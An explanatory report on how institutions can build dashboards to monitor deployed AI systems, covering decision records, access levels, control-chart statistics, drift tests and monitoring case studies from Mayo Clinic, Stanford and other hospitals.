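# Institutional dashboards for monitoring AI systems: what administrators should track and who should have access

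## What a governance dashboard is and what it is built on

A governance dashboard displays data from an AI system's logs so that the people answerable for the system can judge how their institution uses it and decide what to change. Hospitals can use one to follow software that reads scans, and public agencies, companies and universities can use one for tools that sort applications, draft documents or answer questions. The dashboard charts trends, which are changes over time in a count, rate or distribution computed from many decisions. It also lists outliers, which are single decisions, users, agents or periods that differ enough from the usual pattern to merit a look. Users can normally export log data, which means copying it out of the system for storage, analysis, audit or legal use.

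Suppose a university's financial-aid office receives 2,000 requests a month, and an AI tool approves each one, refuses it, or refers it to a caseworker. The tool refuses 240 requests in September and 340 in October. A governance dashboard is for the person at the university who should notice the increase, find out what caused it, and stop the tool if it is at fault.

### Monitors, audits and checklists

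The engineers who run the tool probably already have a display that tracks response times, error messages, cost and often drift, a change over time in the inputs an AI system receives or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. That display could show no problems all through October. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and notes that a system can stay online and return technically valid responses while its accuracy or fairness gets worse. The paper divides a deployed system into five layers. Most monitoring concentrates on the layer where the model turns an input into an output. A governance dashboard belongs mainly to the "application and business" layer, where outputs reach people and questions of compliance and accountability arise. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and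 compliance is among the properties they monitor least. The two displays can share data, but an engineer mostly wants to know whether the tool runs as designed, while the director of financial aid wants to know whether students are getting the right decisions.

An audit covers a fixed period in the past. An auditor who sampled September would find a refusal rate of 12% and might reasonably approve it, a few weeks before the rate jumped. A dashboard can supply auditors with an export and help them choose which months to sample, but it can't replace them, because they are independent of the aid office and can examine a file in more depth than a chart allows.

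Canada has a well-developed example of the compliance checklist. Federal departments that automate decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. They complete it at the start of design and again before launch, publish the result, and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The answers place the project at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. Several questions concern logs, including whether the audit trail captures all the system's recommendations or decisions and whether the department has monitoring in place to detect changes in performance. These are the right questions, but departments answer them with a yes or a no, and a yes that was true in August is still true in October, when refusals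 have gone up by a hundred. The checklist can push an institution into keeping a log, but someone still has to read the log to notice that change.

### The decision record

Everything on the dashboard comes from decision records. A decision record is the stored entry for one output or action of the AI system, and it has six basic fields. The last one shows any override, which is a human decision that rejects or changes what the AI system proposed.

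| Field | Entry for one aid request | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 10:42 | Whether refusals rose, and when |
| System version | 4.2 | Whether an update caused the rise |
| Input, or a pointer to it | Link to the form and income documents | Whether the refusal was correct |
| Output | Refuse | How many students the tool refused |
| Person involved | Caseworker 17 | Who checked the refusal, if anyone did |
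| What happened next | Overturned on appeal, 9 November | How often people overrule the tool |

The version is easy to leave out of the records, but omitting it makes a change in the refusal rate harder to explain. Suppose the vendor replaced version 4.1 with 4.2 early in October. The old version handled 400 requests that month and refused 48, the usual 12%. The new one handled 1,600 and refused 292, just over 18%. If every record includes the version, the director can quickly separate the two groups and call the vendor. Otherwise, the director sees only a monthly rate of 17% and has to guess why it rose. The date might serve as a substitute if every user received the update at the same time, but a vendor may well release it in stages. The Canadian questionnaire includes an item on whether the audit trail identifies "precisely which version of the system was used" for each decision.

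*Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, also says that agencies may need to keep earlier versions of a system's rules in working order. This is because the law sometimes requires a backdated decision under the rules of an earlier year. The Ombudsman also wants the trail to start from the legal authority for the decision and to include the decision-maker's reasoning wherever the law leaves room for judgement. An aid office that lets caseworkers weigh "exceptional hardship" would do well to add a field for their reasoning.

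Besides decision records, there are audit logs and content logs. An audit log records who did what in a system, including who changed settings and who read other people's data. If a member of staff lowered the income limit on 7 October, the decision records will show the refusals that followed, but only the audit log will show who made the change. The Ombudsman's advisory checklist includes who created, modified and finally decided a document, and when. For private or commercially confidential matters, it also includes who viewed the document and when. A content log holds the text of prompts, answers or transcripts, rather than facts about them such as time and user. For the aid tool, it might contain a student's letter about a parent's illness. Every log has a retention period, which is how long the institution keeps it before deleting it, and the law sets a minimum for some logs.

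### From record to action

The university can produce three different things from one set of records. The monthly refusal rate is the number of records marked "refuse" divided by the total number of records, which was 240 out of 2,000 in September and 340 out of 2,000 in October. The director cannot read 340 files, so the list of unusual refusals includes only those where the office had approved the same student a year earlier on nearly the same income. That might leave 19 files, which the director could read in a morning. The auditor's file is an export with one row per decision for the two months, with request numbers in place of names, plus the full documents for a random sample of 50.

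None of these changes anything for a student until someone acts. The records feed a measure, and when the measure crosses a threshold, a named person has a specific action to take. In the aid office, the measure is the monthly refusal rate and the threshold is 15%. When the rate crosses it, the director of financial aid must, within two working days, route every refusal to a caseworker until the vendor has explained the change. The choice of 15% is a judgement. A move from 12% to 13% may be noise, and one way to set the threshold is to use a control chart, which plots the measure over time with limits that mark the range expected from ordinary variation. Poor thresholds are a common complaint. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report trouble with thresholds, including staff who become desensitised to false alarms.

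A dashboard only displays information unless it is tied to a named person and an action. Naveed and colleagues split monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyze, respond) and put dashboards under "notify". They count something as a response only if it changes the system or starts such a change, so an alert by itself doesn't qualify. On their evidence, the field is far better at finding and announcing problems than at explaining or fixing them. Thirty sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, and only ten offer anything to address this. This is decent evidence that the later stages are often weak, but there is much less evidence that a given dashboard helps. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation and nine report a test in live production.

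The person legally responsible for automated decisions may be the wrong person to monitor the dashboard. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which guides the drafting of Australian federal laws, says that a provision authorising automated decisions must nominate someone, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility for them. This is usually the minister or a very senior official, such as the head of the department. A department head is unlikely to study refusal charts every month, so the dashboard also needs to name a less senior person who has the time to monitor it and the authority to suspend the tool. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to decide early who will monitor the system and who will act on the data.

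### Three levels of access

People can be shown the logs at three levels of detail. Totals are counts, rates and averages, such as the 17%. Facts about single events include a decision's request number, time, version, outcome and caseworker, but not its text. Full content is everything, including the income documents and the letter about the sick parent. Totals are the least intrusive, though a total drawn from very few records can still identify someone. If only one student in a small programme asked for aid, a 100% refusal rate for that programme reveals that the student was refused.

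The right level of monitoring depends on its purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, distinguishes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns across many cases and change the system, the training or the workflow. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. People follow the same loop at each layer: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

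In the aid office, this means a caseworker sees the full content of their own assigned requests and nothing about anyone else's. The director needs totals, event facts and the content of the 19 odd refusals. A compliance officer needs event facts and a sample of full files. The vice-president for finance needs only totals, so access does not rise with rank here.

Security practice puts this into effect through role-based access and least privilege. Role-based access gives permissions to job roles instead of individuals, so that each role sees only what its work needs. A caseworker who moves to admissions, for example, loses access to the aid files. Least privilege means giving no more access than the task needs. The least-privilege entry in the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency, also covers logging the use of privileged functions and reviewing users'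 privileges, which tend to accumulate otherwise.

Separation of duties means that no one person can both act and erase the record of it. The NIST control, as it appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, applies this to security staff too. Those who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, so that anyone abusing their access would need an accomplice. At the university, whoever can change the aid tool's income limit should not be able to delete the entry that records the change. The Ombudsman allows decision-makers to edit the letter of reasons that goes to an applicant, to make it readable, but says users must not be able to alter the audit trail behind it.

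Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, offers an *AI governance dashboard* whose access permissions correspond fairly well to the three levels. Users with permission to view the dashboard can see charts of, for example, the ten automations that use AI most often. Clicking a bar leads towards the log of prompts and responses, but an administrator must grant separate permissions to view prompt details and the event log. Users can also download reports for internal audits.

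It has gaps, which the company documents. Developers who hold the extra permissions can view data for all automations in the organisation, including those they had no part in. The permissions therefore restrict access by kind of log but not by whose work it records, which falls short of least privilege. According to Automation Anywhere, the prompt and response text is also missing wherever a developer has switched off data logging for a particular AI function. There can be good privacy reasons to do this, but it leaves the person who builds an automation in control of the evidence about it. An institution that cares about separation of duties would want someone else to approve each use of the switch. The charts count runs, model calls and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter use). An aid office could learn from them that its tool ran 2,000 times, but it would need a measure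 of its own to learn that the tool had refused 340 students.

### How the displays fail

Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and reading head scans. For most of these cases, they listed ways the supporting dashboards and logs could fail. The lists are expert judgement about plausible failures and don't include how often each occurs. They overlap a good deal, which is some reason to take them seriously.

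Logs can be incomplete. An insulin pump may fail to sync, and its log may contain nothing about exercise or illness. In the aid office, if a caseworker corrects a wrong refusal by telephone but never enters the override, the student is helped but the tool looks better than it is. Facts about outcomes also often arrive late or never, a problem that 15 of the sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues report. An appeal against an October refusal may not succeed until December. If the student instead gives up and leaves the university without appealing, the refusal looks the same in the records as a correct one.

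It can also be difficult to follow a case from one system to another. If the aid tool stores a request number and the payments office stores a student number, nobody can check whether approved students received their money unless someone has kept a table linking the two. Naveed and colleagues recommend shared identifiers that stay with a request in every system that handles it. An institution can add these far more easily at the start than later.

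Totals can also hide serious errors. For the head scans, Gaube and colleagues list "aggregation masking clinically meaningful errors". Suppose the aid tool refuses 240 requests in January and 240 in February, a steady 12%. Forty requests each month come from students who grew up in foster care and have no parental income to report. The tool refuses 6 of these in January and 30 in February, when by chance it refuses 24 fewer requests from other students. The monthly chart stays flat, so the change is visible only if someone decided in advance to count that group separately and the records contain the field that identifies it.

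The opposite mistake is to read too much into a change on the chart. A higher refusal rate might mean a faulty update, or it might mean that more applicants this month have incomes above the limit. Naveed and colleagues stress that a shift in a system's outputs does not by itself establish that its performance has fallen. Somebody has to open files and check. This is the practical reason to give the director access to the content of a few odd refusals as well as to the chart.

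Other failures come from the people doing the monitoring. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. They warn that nominal oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is blamed for failures they lack the power to prevent. In their hiring example, writing down roles and thresholds exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. If the director of financial aid and the compliance officer both receive the 17% alert, with no rule about who acts first, each may assume the other has already called the vendor.

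## Mayo Clinic radiology: run counts, control charts and failure patterns

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into clinical practice since 2019. Twelve outline organs or other structures on a scan, and the other five process images, for example by removing noise. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the radiology team responsible for the algorithms monitors them. The team is reporting on its own work, but the paper is unusually specific about what went wrong.

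Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. The body-composition algorithm accounts for almost four-fifths of that, with 8,158 runs in an average week. The one that measures the liver and spleen runs 451 times, one that traces nerve pathways in the brain (tractography) runs 29 times, and two others run 4 times each. If tractography stopped, the total would drop by about 0.3%, and nobody looking at a chart of the total would notice. Mayo's main dashboard can show all the algorithms together or any one of them alone.

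### Who checks what

The team began monitoring in earnest in the spring of 2024, when it wrote a separate plan for each algorithm.

| How often | What they check | Who sees it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Technical failures, high memory use, errors reported by users | IT staff | Automatic email alerts and support tickets |
| Weekly | Run counts, running times, failures, changes in scans and patients | Leadership, the person who proposed the algorithm, the monitoring team | Dashboards for the first two; control charts, analysis scripts and an email of run counts for the team |
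| Yearly | All of the above, plus feedback from users | The monitoring team, for the committee that oversees radiology AI | A review of each algorithm |

Leaders see figures for the whole programme, proponents see more detail on one algorithm, and the team works with data on individual scans. These levels are close to the division between totals, event facts and full content.

The record of what people did with the outputs is less complete. For four algorithms, radiologists use an in-house viewer called ROCKET, where they can accept a result, send it back for rework or reject it. For another four, imaging specialists correct the AI's outline before a clinician sees it. Staff also review the output of the remaining nine, but no system captures a formal response, so disagreements enter the record only when somebody files a ticket.

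### Four ways to count use

The team has four measures of whether anyone uses an algorithm, and each of them is wrong in its own way.

Run counts are available for every algorithm, but they overstate use. Software automatically sends each suitable scan to the algorithm so the result is ready if a radiologist wants it, and the count includes runs whose results nobody looks at. ROCKET interactions are probably the most accurate measure, but they tend to understate use because a radiologist can read a result and rely on it without clicking anything.

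The team also counts orders for two algorithms, but this count can be too high or too low. These algorithms run only if the radiologist who plans the scan chooses a protocol that produces the right images, and they then run even if nobody ordered them. The last measure is whether the radiology report mentions the algorithm or its results. Mentions are hard to find because radiologists often rewrite the template text, and someone who reads a denoised image may have no reason to mention the denoising.

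An administrator deciding whether to keep paying for an algorithm needs at least two of these. Many runs with very few clicks could mean that the result is useless or that radiologists read it without clicking, and somebody would have to ask them which it is.

### What the monitoring turned up

Two algorithms' weekly run counts fell to zero, and the team spotted both cases in the weekly email and on the control charts. The tractography algorithm stopped running because the text description attached to the relevant MRI images had changed and no longer matched the rule that sent them to the algorithm. Staff ran it on request until the team had updated the rule. The other algorithm outlined the prostate for radiotherapy planning. Its images still had the expected description, but a change elsewhere in the technical architecture stopped them from reaching the algorithm. The person who had proposed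 the algorithm pointed out that Mayo already had another suitable model, so the team retired the old one.

Before 2024, the team often learned from radiologists that results were missing, and the radiologists' reports were delayed in the meantime. Cook and colleagues say monitoring now catches these problems earlier, but give no figures for how much earlier.

In another week, ROCKET interactions with the body-composition algorithm jumped above the control chart's upper limit. The team traced the jump to one new user, who wanted results from a kidney-stone algorithm but was also clicking on the body-composition results by mistake because of how ROCKET listed them. These clicks mattered because an interaction can put information into a patient's record. The team explained the problem and improved its training materials. It could identify the cause only because it could see clicks by user as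 well as the weekly total.

The most time-consuming problem involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain. It often crashed without producing anything, and an imaging specialist then had to draw the outline from scratch. The median turnaround was 19 minutes with an AI outline to start from and 44 minutes without one. Specialists filed tickets, but each failure seemed isolated. The team found the pattern only in its 2024 annual review, when it compared failed scans with successful ones. The failed scans had large images and thin slices in common. New photon-counting CT scanners often produce scans like these, so many of the failures came from them, though plenty of scans from those machines worked.

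The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm while it developed a new model to handle them. This saved time, because some of the large images had been running for over an hour before they failed, longer than a specialist typically needed to do the whole job by hand.

The monthly failure rate on the failure chart rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. A running average combines a bad month with all the good ones before it, so five months at 1% followed by one at 9% average about 2.3%. Administrators should therefore look at each month's rate separately.

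The logs lacked some of the information the team needed. In the annual review, users of AutoFuse, which aligns PET scans with CT or MRI, said that it saved them a great deal of time and that they wanted it to work with more radioactive tracers. The team made adding tracers a priority.

### The arithmetic of a control chart

Any weekly count goes up and down. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) borrow two terms from hospital quality control to describe this variation. Common-cause variation is the predictable noise of a stable process, while special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a broken routing rule. Control chart limits are conventionally three standard deviations above and below the average. A point outside them probably has a special cause that somebody should look for.

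The simplest way to get the standard deviation of a count is to use the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the standard deviation under this model as the square root of the average. The liver and spleen algorithm averages 451 runs a week, so its standard deviation is about 21.2. Three times that is about 64, which puts the limits at about 387 and 515 runs. A week with 370 runs needs an explanation because it falls below the lower limit.

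Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a compromise between missing faults and raising false alarms. If the points follow a bell curve, about 27 in every 10,000 will be false alarms, according to Maghsoodloo's notes on statistical process control. With one point a week for each of 17 algorithms, that is two or three false alarms a year. Limits at two standard deviations would produce about 40. The trade-off is worse when the events of interest are rare, as they are for companies that monitor thousands of AI agents for misuse.

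Under the model, a week with no runs is stronger evidence of a failure when an algorithm normally runs often. Tractography averages 29 runs a week, so the chance of a week with none is e⁻²⁹, or about 1 in 4 trillion, and the team could be certain that something had broken. For an algorithm that averages 4 runs a week, the chance is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, so an empty week is expected about once a year even when nothing is wrong.

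The chart cannot flag that week anyway. With an average of 4, the standard deviation is 2 and the upper limit is 10, as in a worked example in ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control*. The lower limit is minus 2. It is above zero only if the average is above 9, and three of Mayo's algorithms fall short of that. One remedy is to count over four weeks. The average becomes 16 and the lower limit 4, so the chart would flag four empty weeks, but the fault might then go unnoticed for a month.

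Rates need slightly different limits, which depend on the number of cases behind each point. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the standard formula as the average rate p, plus or minus three times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of cases. The university aid office's AI tool normally refuses 12% of requests. With 2,000 requests a month, the limits are 9.8% and 14.2%, so a rise to 13% could be noise, but October's 17% is too high to be. With only 200 requests, the limits would be about 5% and 19%, and 17% would fall within them.

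Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, found a real case of this at a children's diabetes clinic. The average blood-sugar measure for April 2020, the first month of Denmark's COVID-19 lockdown, appeared to exceed the upper limit. The clinic had seen far fewer patients than usual that month, and once the limits accounted for the smaller number of patients, the average fell within them.

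### Why real weeks vary more

The Poisson limits are too narrow for most hospital counts because patients don't arrive independently at a steady rate. Holidays, staff absences, broken scanners and flu seasons each affect many appointments at once.

van Bussel, Rouppe van der Voort and colleagues (2018), in *Demand, capacity, and access of the outpatient clinic*, counted requests for new appointments at a Dutch orthopaedic clinic. The average was 218 a week and the standard deviation was 27, where the Poisson model would predict about 15. Requests averaged 178 in holiday weeks and 241 in the two weeks after a holiday. Poisson limits for this clinic would run from 174 to 262. The quietest week had 159 requests and the busiest 275, so both would have set off an alarm. Limits based on the actual standard deviation would run from 137 to 299 and flag neither.

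Radiology counts can also vary more than a Poisson model predicts. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic and COVID vaccination campaign* (Battaglia, Manti and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 552 imaging examinations a week at a university hospital in southern Italy in the year before the pandemic. The middle half of the weeks spanned 120 examinations, compared with about 32 under a Poisson model. If the run counts for Mayo's liver and spleen algorithm varied in the same proportion, its control limits would be closer to 230 and 670 than to 387 and 515.

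There are two common solutions. Laney's charts keep the theoretical formula but widen or narrow the limits to match the variation in the data. The other approach ignores the theory and estimates the spread from the counts themselves, for instance from the differences between one week and the next.

Mayo bases its limits for counts on data from before the current calendar year, so a fault that starts in March can't shift them that year. But this works less well for new algorithms. The liver and spleen algorithm reached full rollout in October 2024, so it had been in full use for only about 13 weeks at the start of 2025. Anhøj and colleagues warn that limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 observations.

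They also point out that such charts are poor at catching small or gradual changes. If the weekly average fell from 451 to 430 and stayed there, few weeks would come near the lower limit of 387. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly deviations, so after ten weeks it would show a shortfall of around 210 runs. In a simulation of a blood-pressure warning system, Feng and colleagues used CUSUM charts with one new patient at each step, and the alarm came five patients after the change.

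### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Run counts can show that scans have stopped arriving, but not that they have changed. To detect changes, Mayo compares scanner settings and patient characteristics with those in the data it used to develop each algorithm. An alert goes out when a new category appears, such as an unfamiliar scanner model, or when a measurement falls outside the range seen before. The team also uses three statistical comparisons.

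The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits measurements such as age or slice thickness. It compares the share of cases at or below each value in the old and new data, and finds the largest gap. If 10% of the old scans and 35% of the new ones have slices of 0.5 mm or less, the gap at 0.5 mm is 25 percentage points. The test then gives the probability that the largest gap would be at least as big as the one found if both sets of scans came from the same source.

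The chi-squared test suits categories such as scanner model. Suppose 10% of scans used to come from a new type of scanner, and this month 80 out of 400 do. If nothing had changed, the expected numbers would be 40 from the new type and 360 from the old, but the actual numbers are 80 and 320. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results, which gives 1,600/40 plus 1,600/360, or about 44. With two categories, chance would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. In the review of the artery algorithm, Mayo's comparison of failures on the two types of scanner gave a value of about 2,800, which practically rules out chance. The value also grows with the number of scans, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

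Unlike the chi-squared test, Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the size of a shift. It compares each of two distributions with their average. On the usual scale, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the scanner example, where the new type went from 10% to 20% of scans, the divergence is about 0.014, which is small even though the chi-squared test gives strong evidence that the shift is real. The divergence has no built-in cut-off, so somebody has to choose one.

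### A change in inputs may not matter

None of these comparisons measures whether the AI still gets the right answer. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The drift detector caught the pandemic after a delay, but the classifier's overall score for telling patients with a condition from those without it, averaged over many conditions, hardly changed. In other experiments, the researchers found that results for single conditions could shift while the average stayed the same.

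In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two chest X-ray classifiers compute from an image, in a way that mathematically could not affect the final outputs. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none. A hospital using the first monitor would have investigated six changes that had no effect on patients.

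The opposite error, missing a real decline in performance, is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the drift monitors gave a reliable signal.

How much a model relies on an input helps determine which alarms to pursue. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to predict which chronic patients will be hospitalized. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one blood test, and Clalit reran the model with and without a correction. The paper concludes that the shift could have affected the final score if the model had given that test more weight.

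An earlier Mayo dashboard applied this idea to Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes how the dashboard listed all 126 inputs with their importance to the model, so that staff could deal with the important ones first. The dashboard showed a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, a common blood test for heart problems, because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that wasn't linked to the model's input. The team linked the new code and didn't need to retrain the model.

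Even so, the team found it hard to agree on how much drift should prompt action. One member might accept a 5% shift that another would want to fix at once. They settled such cases by email, whereas some hospitals, including Stanford's and Vanderbilt's, specify an action for each measure in the monitoring plan.

### Late and missing answers

Usually nobody has the right answers needed to check an AI's outputs directly. Control Tower's team had no confirmed outcomes, so it watched for shifts in the predicted risks. For three of the 17 algorithms at Mayo radiology, the team can compare the AI's outline with one that a specialist has corrected. For the other 14, it relies largely on staff to notice and report bad outputs. All the faults that Cook and colleagues describe in detail involved scans that never arrived, results that never appeared or a user who clicked on the wrong thing. An algorithm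 that became less accurate without such an obvious fault would have been much harder to find.

Correct answers sometimes arrive too late for an alarm to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested an alarm that used correct answers to detect when precision had dropped by more than 5%. When the answers were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, it went off several simulation steps later, with each step representing about 1.7 days. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it never went off before the simulation ended.

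Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a stand-in for a later one. If a model predicts survival at 30 days, the hospital can check how well it predicts survival at 5 days. The stand-in doesn't have to meet the standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

In radiology, the radiologist's final report usually stands in for the correct answer. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe, who most often monitored AI by going back and comparing its results with the reports by hand. This takes a lot of expert time, and radiologists often resist requests to verify results as they work. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) tests a method that takes less expert time, in which several language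 models read the reports and together produce the reference answer for a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. It's a sensible idea, but a radiologist who saw the AI's result before writing the report may have been swayed by it, in which case their agreement wouldn't show that the AI was right.

A useful prediction can also make itself look wrong. If a system warns of dangerously low blood pressure, staff give fluids or drugs. When the patient's pressure then stays normal, the warning looks like a false alarm in the log. Feng and colleagues observe that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. The cleanest remedy is to withhold predictions for a random group of patients, which a hospital may reasonably consider unethical. Statistical corrections work only if strong assumptions hold the whole time.

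### The case for formal tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should stop relying on occasional manual checks and treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

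In their scheme, a hospital tests separately for a change in the data and for a fall in performance. For the second test, it must decide in advance how large a fall it will tolerate. If M₀ is the accuracy before launch, M₁ the accuracy now and τ the tolerated fall, the hospital starts by assuming that M₀ − M₁ is at most τ, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. This way, the rate of false alarms is known, another analyst can repeat the test, and nobody can move the threshold after seeing the result. The tolerance also keeps a hospital with a huge number of cases from raising an alarm over a trivial difference.

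The main difficulty in monitoring accuracy is getting enough correct answers to check the algorithm's output against. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a standard test needs about 540 checked cases from before the change and 540 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting any fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If someone checked every case, the second batch would take just over a week to accumulate for Mayo's liver and spleen algorithm, more than four months for tractography, and two and a half years for an algorithm with 4 runs a week.

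Tests for drift don't need correct answers, but they still need large samples. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients, their detector never came close to a significant result with 500 images, and with 4,000 it reached one only after a 40% increase. A small radiology provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. With 126 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, as in Control Tower, about six inputs would turn red even if nothing had changed. Statistical corrections can reduce these false alarms, but they make the tests somewhat less sensitive. The standard tests also assume that cases within each period are independent. Hospital data can easily violate that assumption, as the holiday dips and rebounds at the Dutch clinic show.

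Dolin and colleagues make a good case for formal tests of accuracy where a hospital may have to defend its threshold to a regulator, but their position paper leaves the shortage of correct answers as an open problem. Much simpler tools were enough for the faults that Mayo found. A weekly email with 17 numbers revealed both broken routes, and a similar email would be a reasonable first step for any hospital that has no monitoring.

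## Stanford and Vanderbilt: tying each measure to a person and an action

At Mayo, the palliative-care dashboard team decided by email how much drift should prompt action. Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, records such decisions in a monitoring plan for each AI system. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework behind these plans. Each plan lists what to measure, when to review each measure, who must act when it changes and what they should do.

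The framework has three principles. System integrity covers whether the tool gets its input data, delivers its output on time and keeps working when the IT systems around it change. Performance covers whether the output is right, even as medical practice and the incoming data change. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. A tool that correctly identifies patients who need a specialist performs well but has no impact if nobody books the appointments.

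Stanford applies the framework to both predictive tools, which produce a score or a label, and generative tools, which write text. In *Trust but verify*, a talk to data scientists, Keyes (2025) said that the three principles also worked for generative tools, but that performance was the hardest of the three to measure.

### A plan for a predictive tool

*Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) describes a tool that fits this format well, although it belongs to a different health system, in the American Midwest. Since 2021, the tool has scored older emergency department patients on their risk of returning with a fall within six months. If the score is above a threshold, an alert interrupts the discharging clinician, who can order or reject a referral to a falls clinic with one click. The clinic can take about five of these referrals a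 week on average.

The operational leaders review the main measure, the number of referrals, every week. If the average moves away from five, they change the risk threshold, either lowering it to flag more patients or raising it to avoid sending the clinic more patients than it can handle. They then check how the change affected the rates of flagging, referral and scheduling.

They would be wise not to react to a single slow week. If referrals arrive independently at an average of five a week, about one week in eight will have two or fewer.

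The plan is weaker on performance. The dashboard leaves out accuracy because nobody knows whether a prediction was right until six months later. Researchers study accuracy separately.

### Following patients from the alert to the clinic

The falls dashboard combines control charts with an alluvial diagram, which shows patients as bands moving from one stage to the next. Wider bands contain more patients. The team counts patients who are eligible, flagged, referred, scheduled for an appointment and seen at the clinic, so a reader can see at which stage patients drop out.

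Suppose clinicians refer 260 patients in a year, the clinic schedules 160 of them, and 120 attend. A chart of referrals would show a steady five a week, exactly on target. The alluvial diagram would show that fewer than half of the referred patients reached the clinic, and it would group the rest by the reason they didn't.

At the real hospital, more patients than expected said they weren't interested, so the team rewrote the referral message in the discharge papers. Early comments suggested that this helped, but the change was too recent to evaluate. The team also found referrals for hospice patients and for patients the falls clinic was already treating, and excluded both groups from the alerts. A check of the model's accuracy could have missed these referrals, because a hospice patient may well be at high risk of falling.

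Collecting the reasons took work. Some schedulers entered them in the intended field, most typed them as a comment, and others put them in a separate note that the designers hadn't expected anyone to use. Software first sorted the notes, and the team confirmed the results by hand. An administrator who wants a chart like this should budget for that labour. The dashboard's code is public.

### A plan for a generative tool

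Stanford's ChatEHR gives language models access to patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automations, each of which runs a fixed prompt on many records, and a chat interface where clinicians can ask about one patient. One automation flags inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags on which they gave feedback, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice care, or about 16 referrals for every 100 flags with feedback.

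The table gives each measure an owner, an interval and a trigger. The measures and current rates are Stanford's. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, describes hospitals that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model, and the owners in the table follow that arrangement. The intervals and triggers are illustrative. They assume 100 reviewed flags a month and use three-standard-deviation limits, like those on Mayo's charts.

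| Principle | Measure | Review | Owner | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, errors, missing data | Weekly | IT professional | A failed run or a missing type of data | Repair the connection and rerun the missed patients |
| Performance | Share of flags that clinicians reject (now 19%) | Monthly | Data scientist | 31% or more | Read the rejected cases, then change the prompt or the model |
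| Impact | Share of confirmed patients referred (now 20%) | Quarterly | Clinical lead | 12% or less | Ask the wards why, then change the workflow or retire the tool |

The check for missing data uses a test set that Stanford keeps for each automation, which contains patients' records and the answers clinicians consider correct. From time to time, staff extract some of the same patients' data again and compare it with the original. If the laboratory results have disappeared, something upstream has broken, even if the language model still returns fluent answers.

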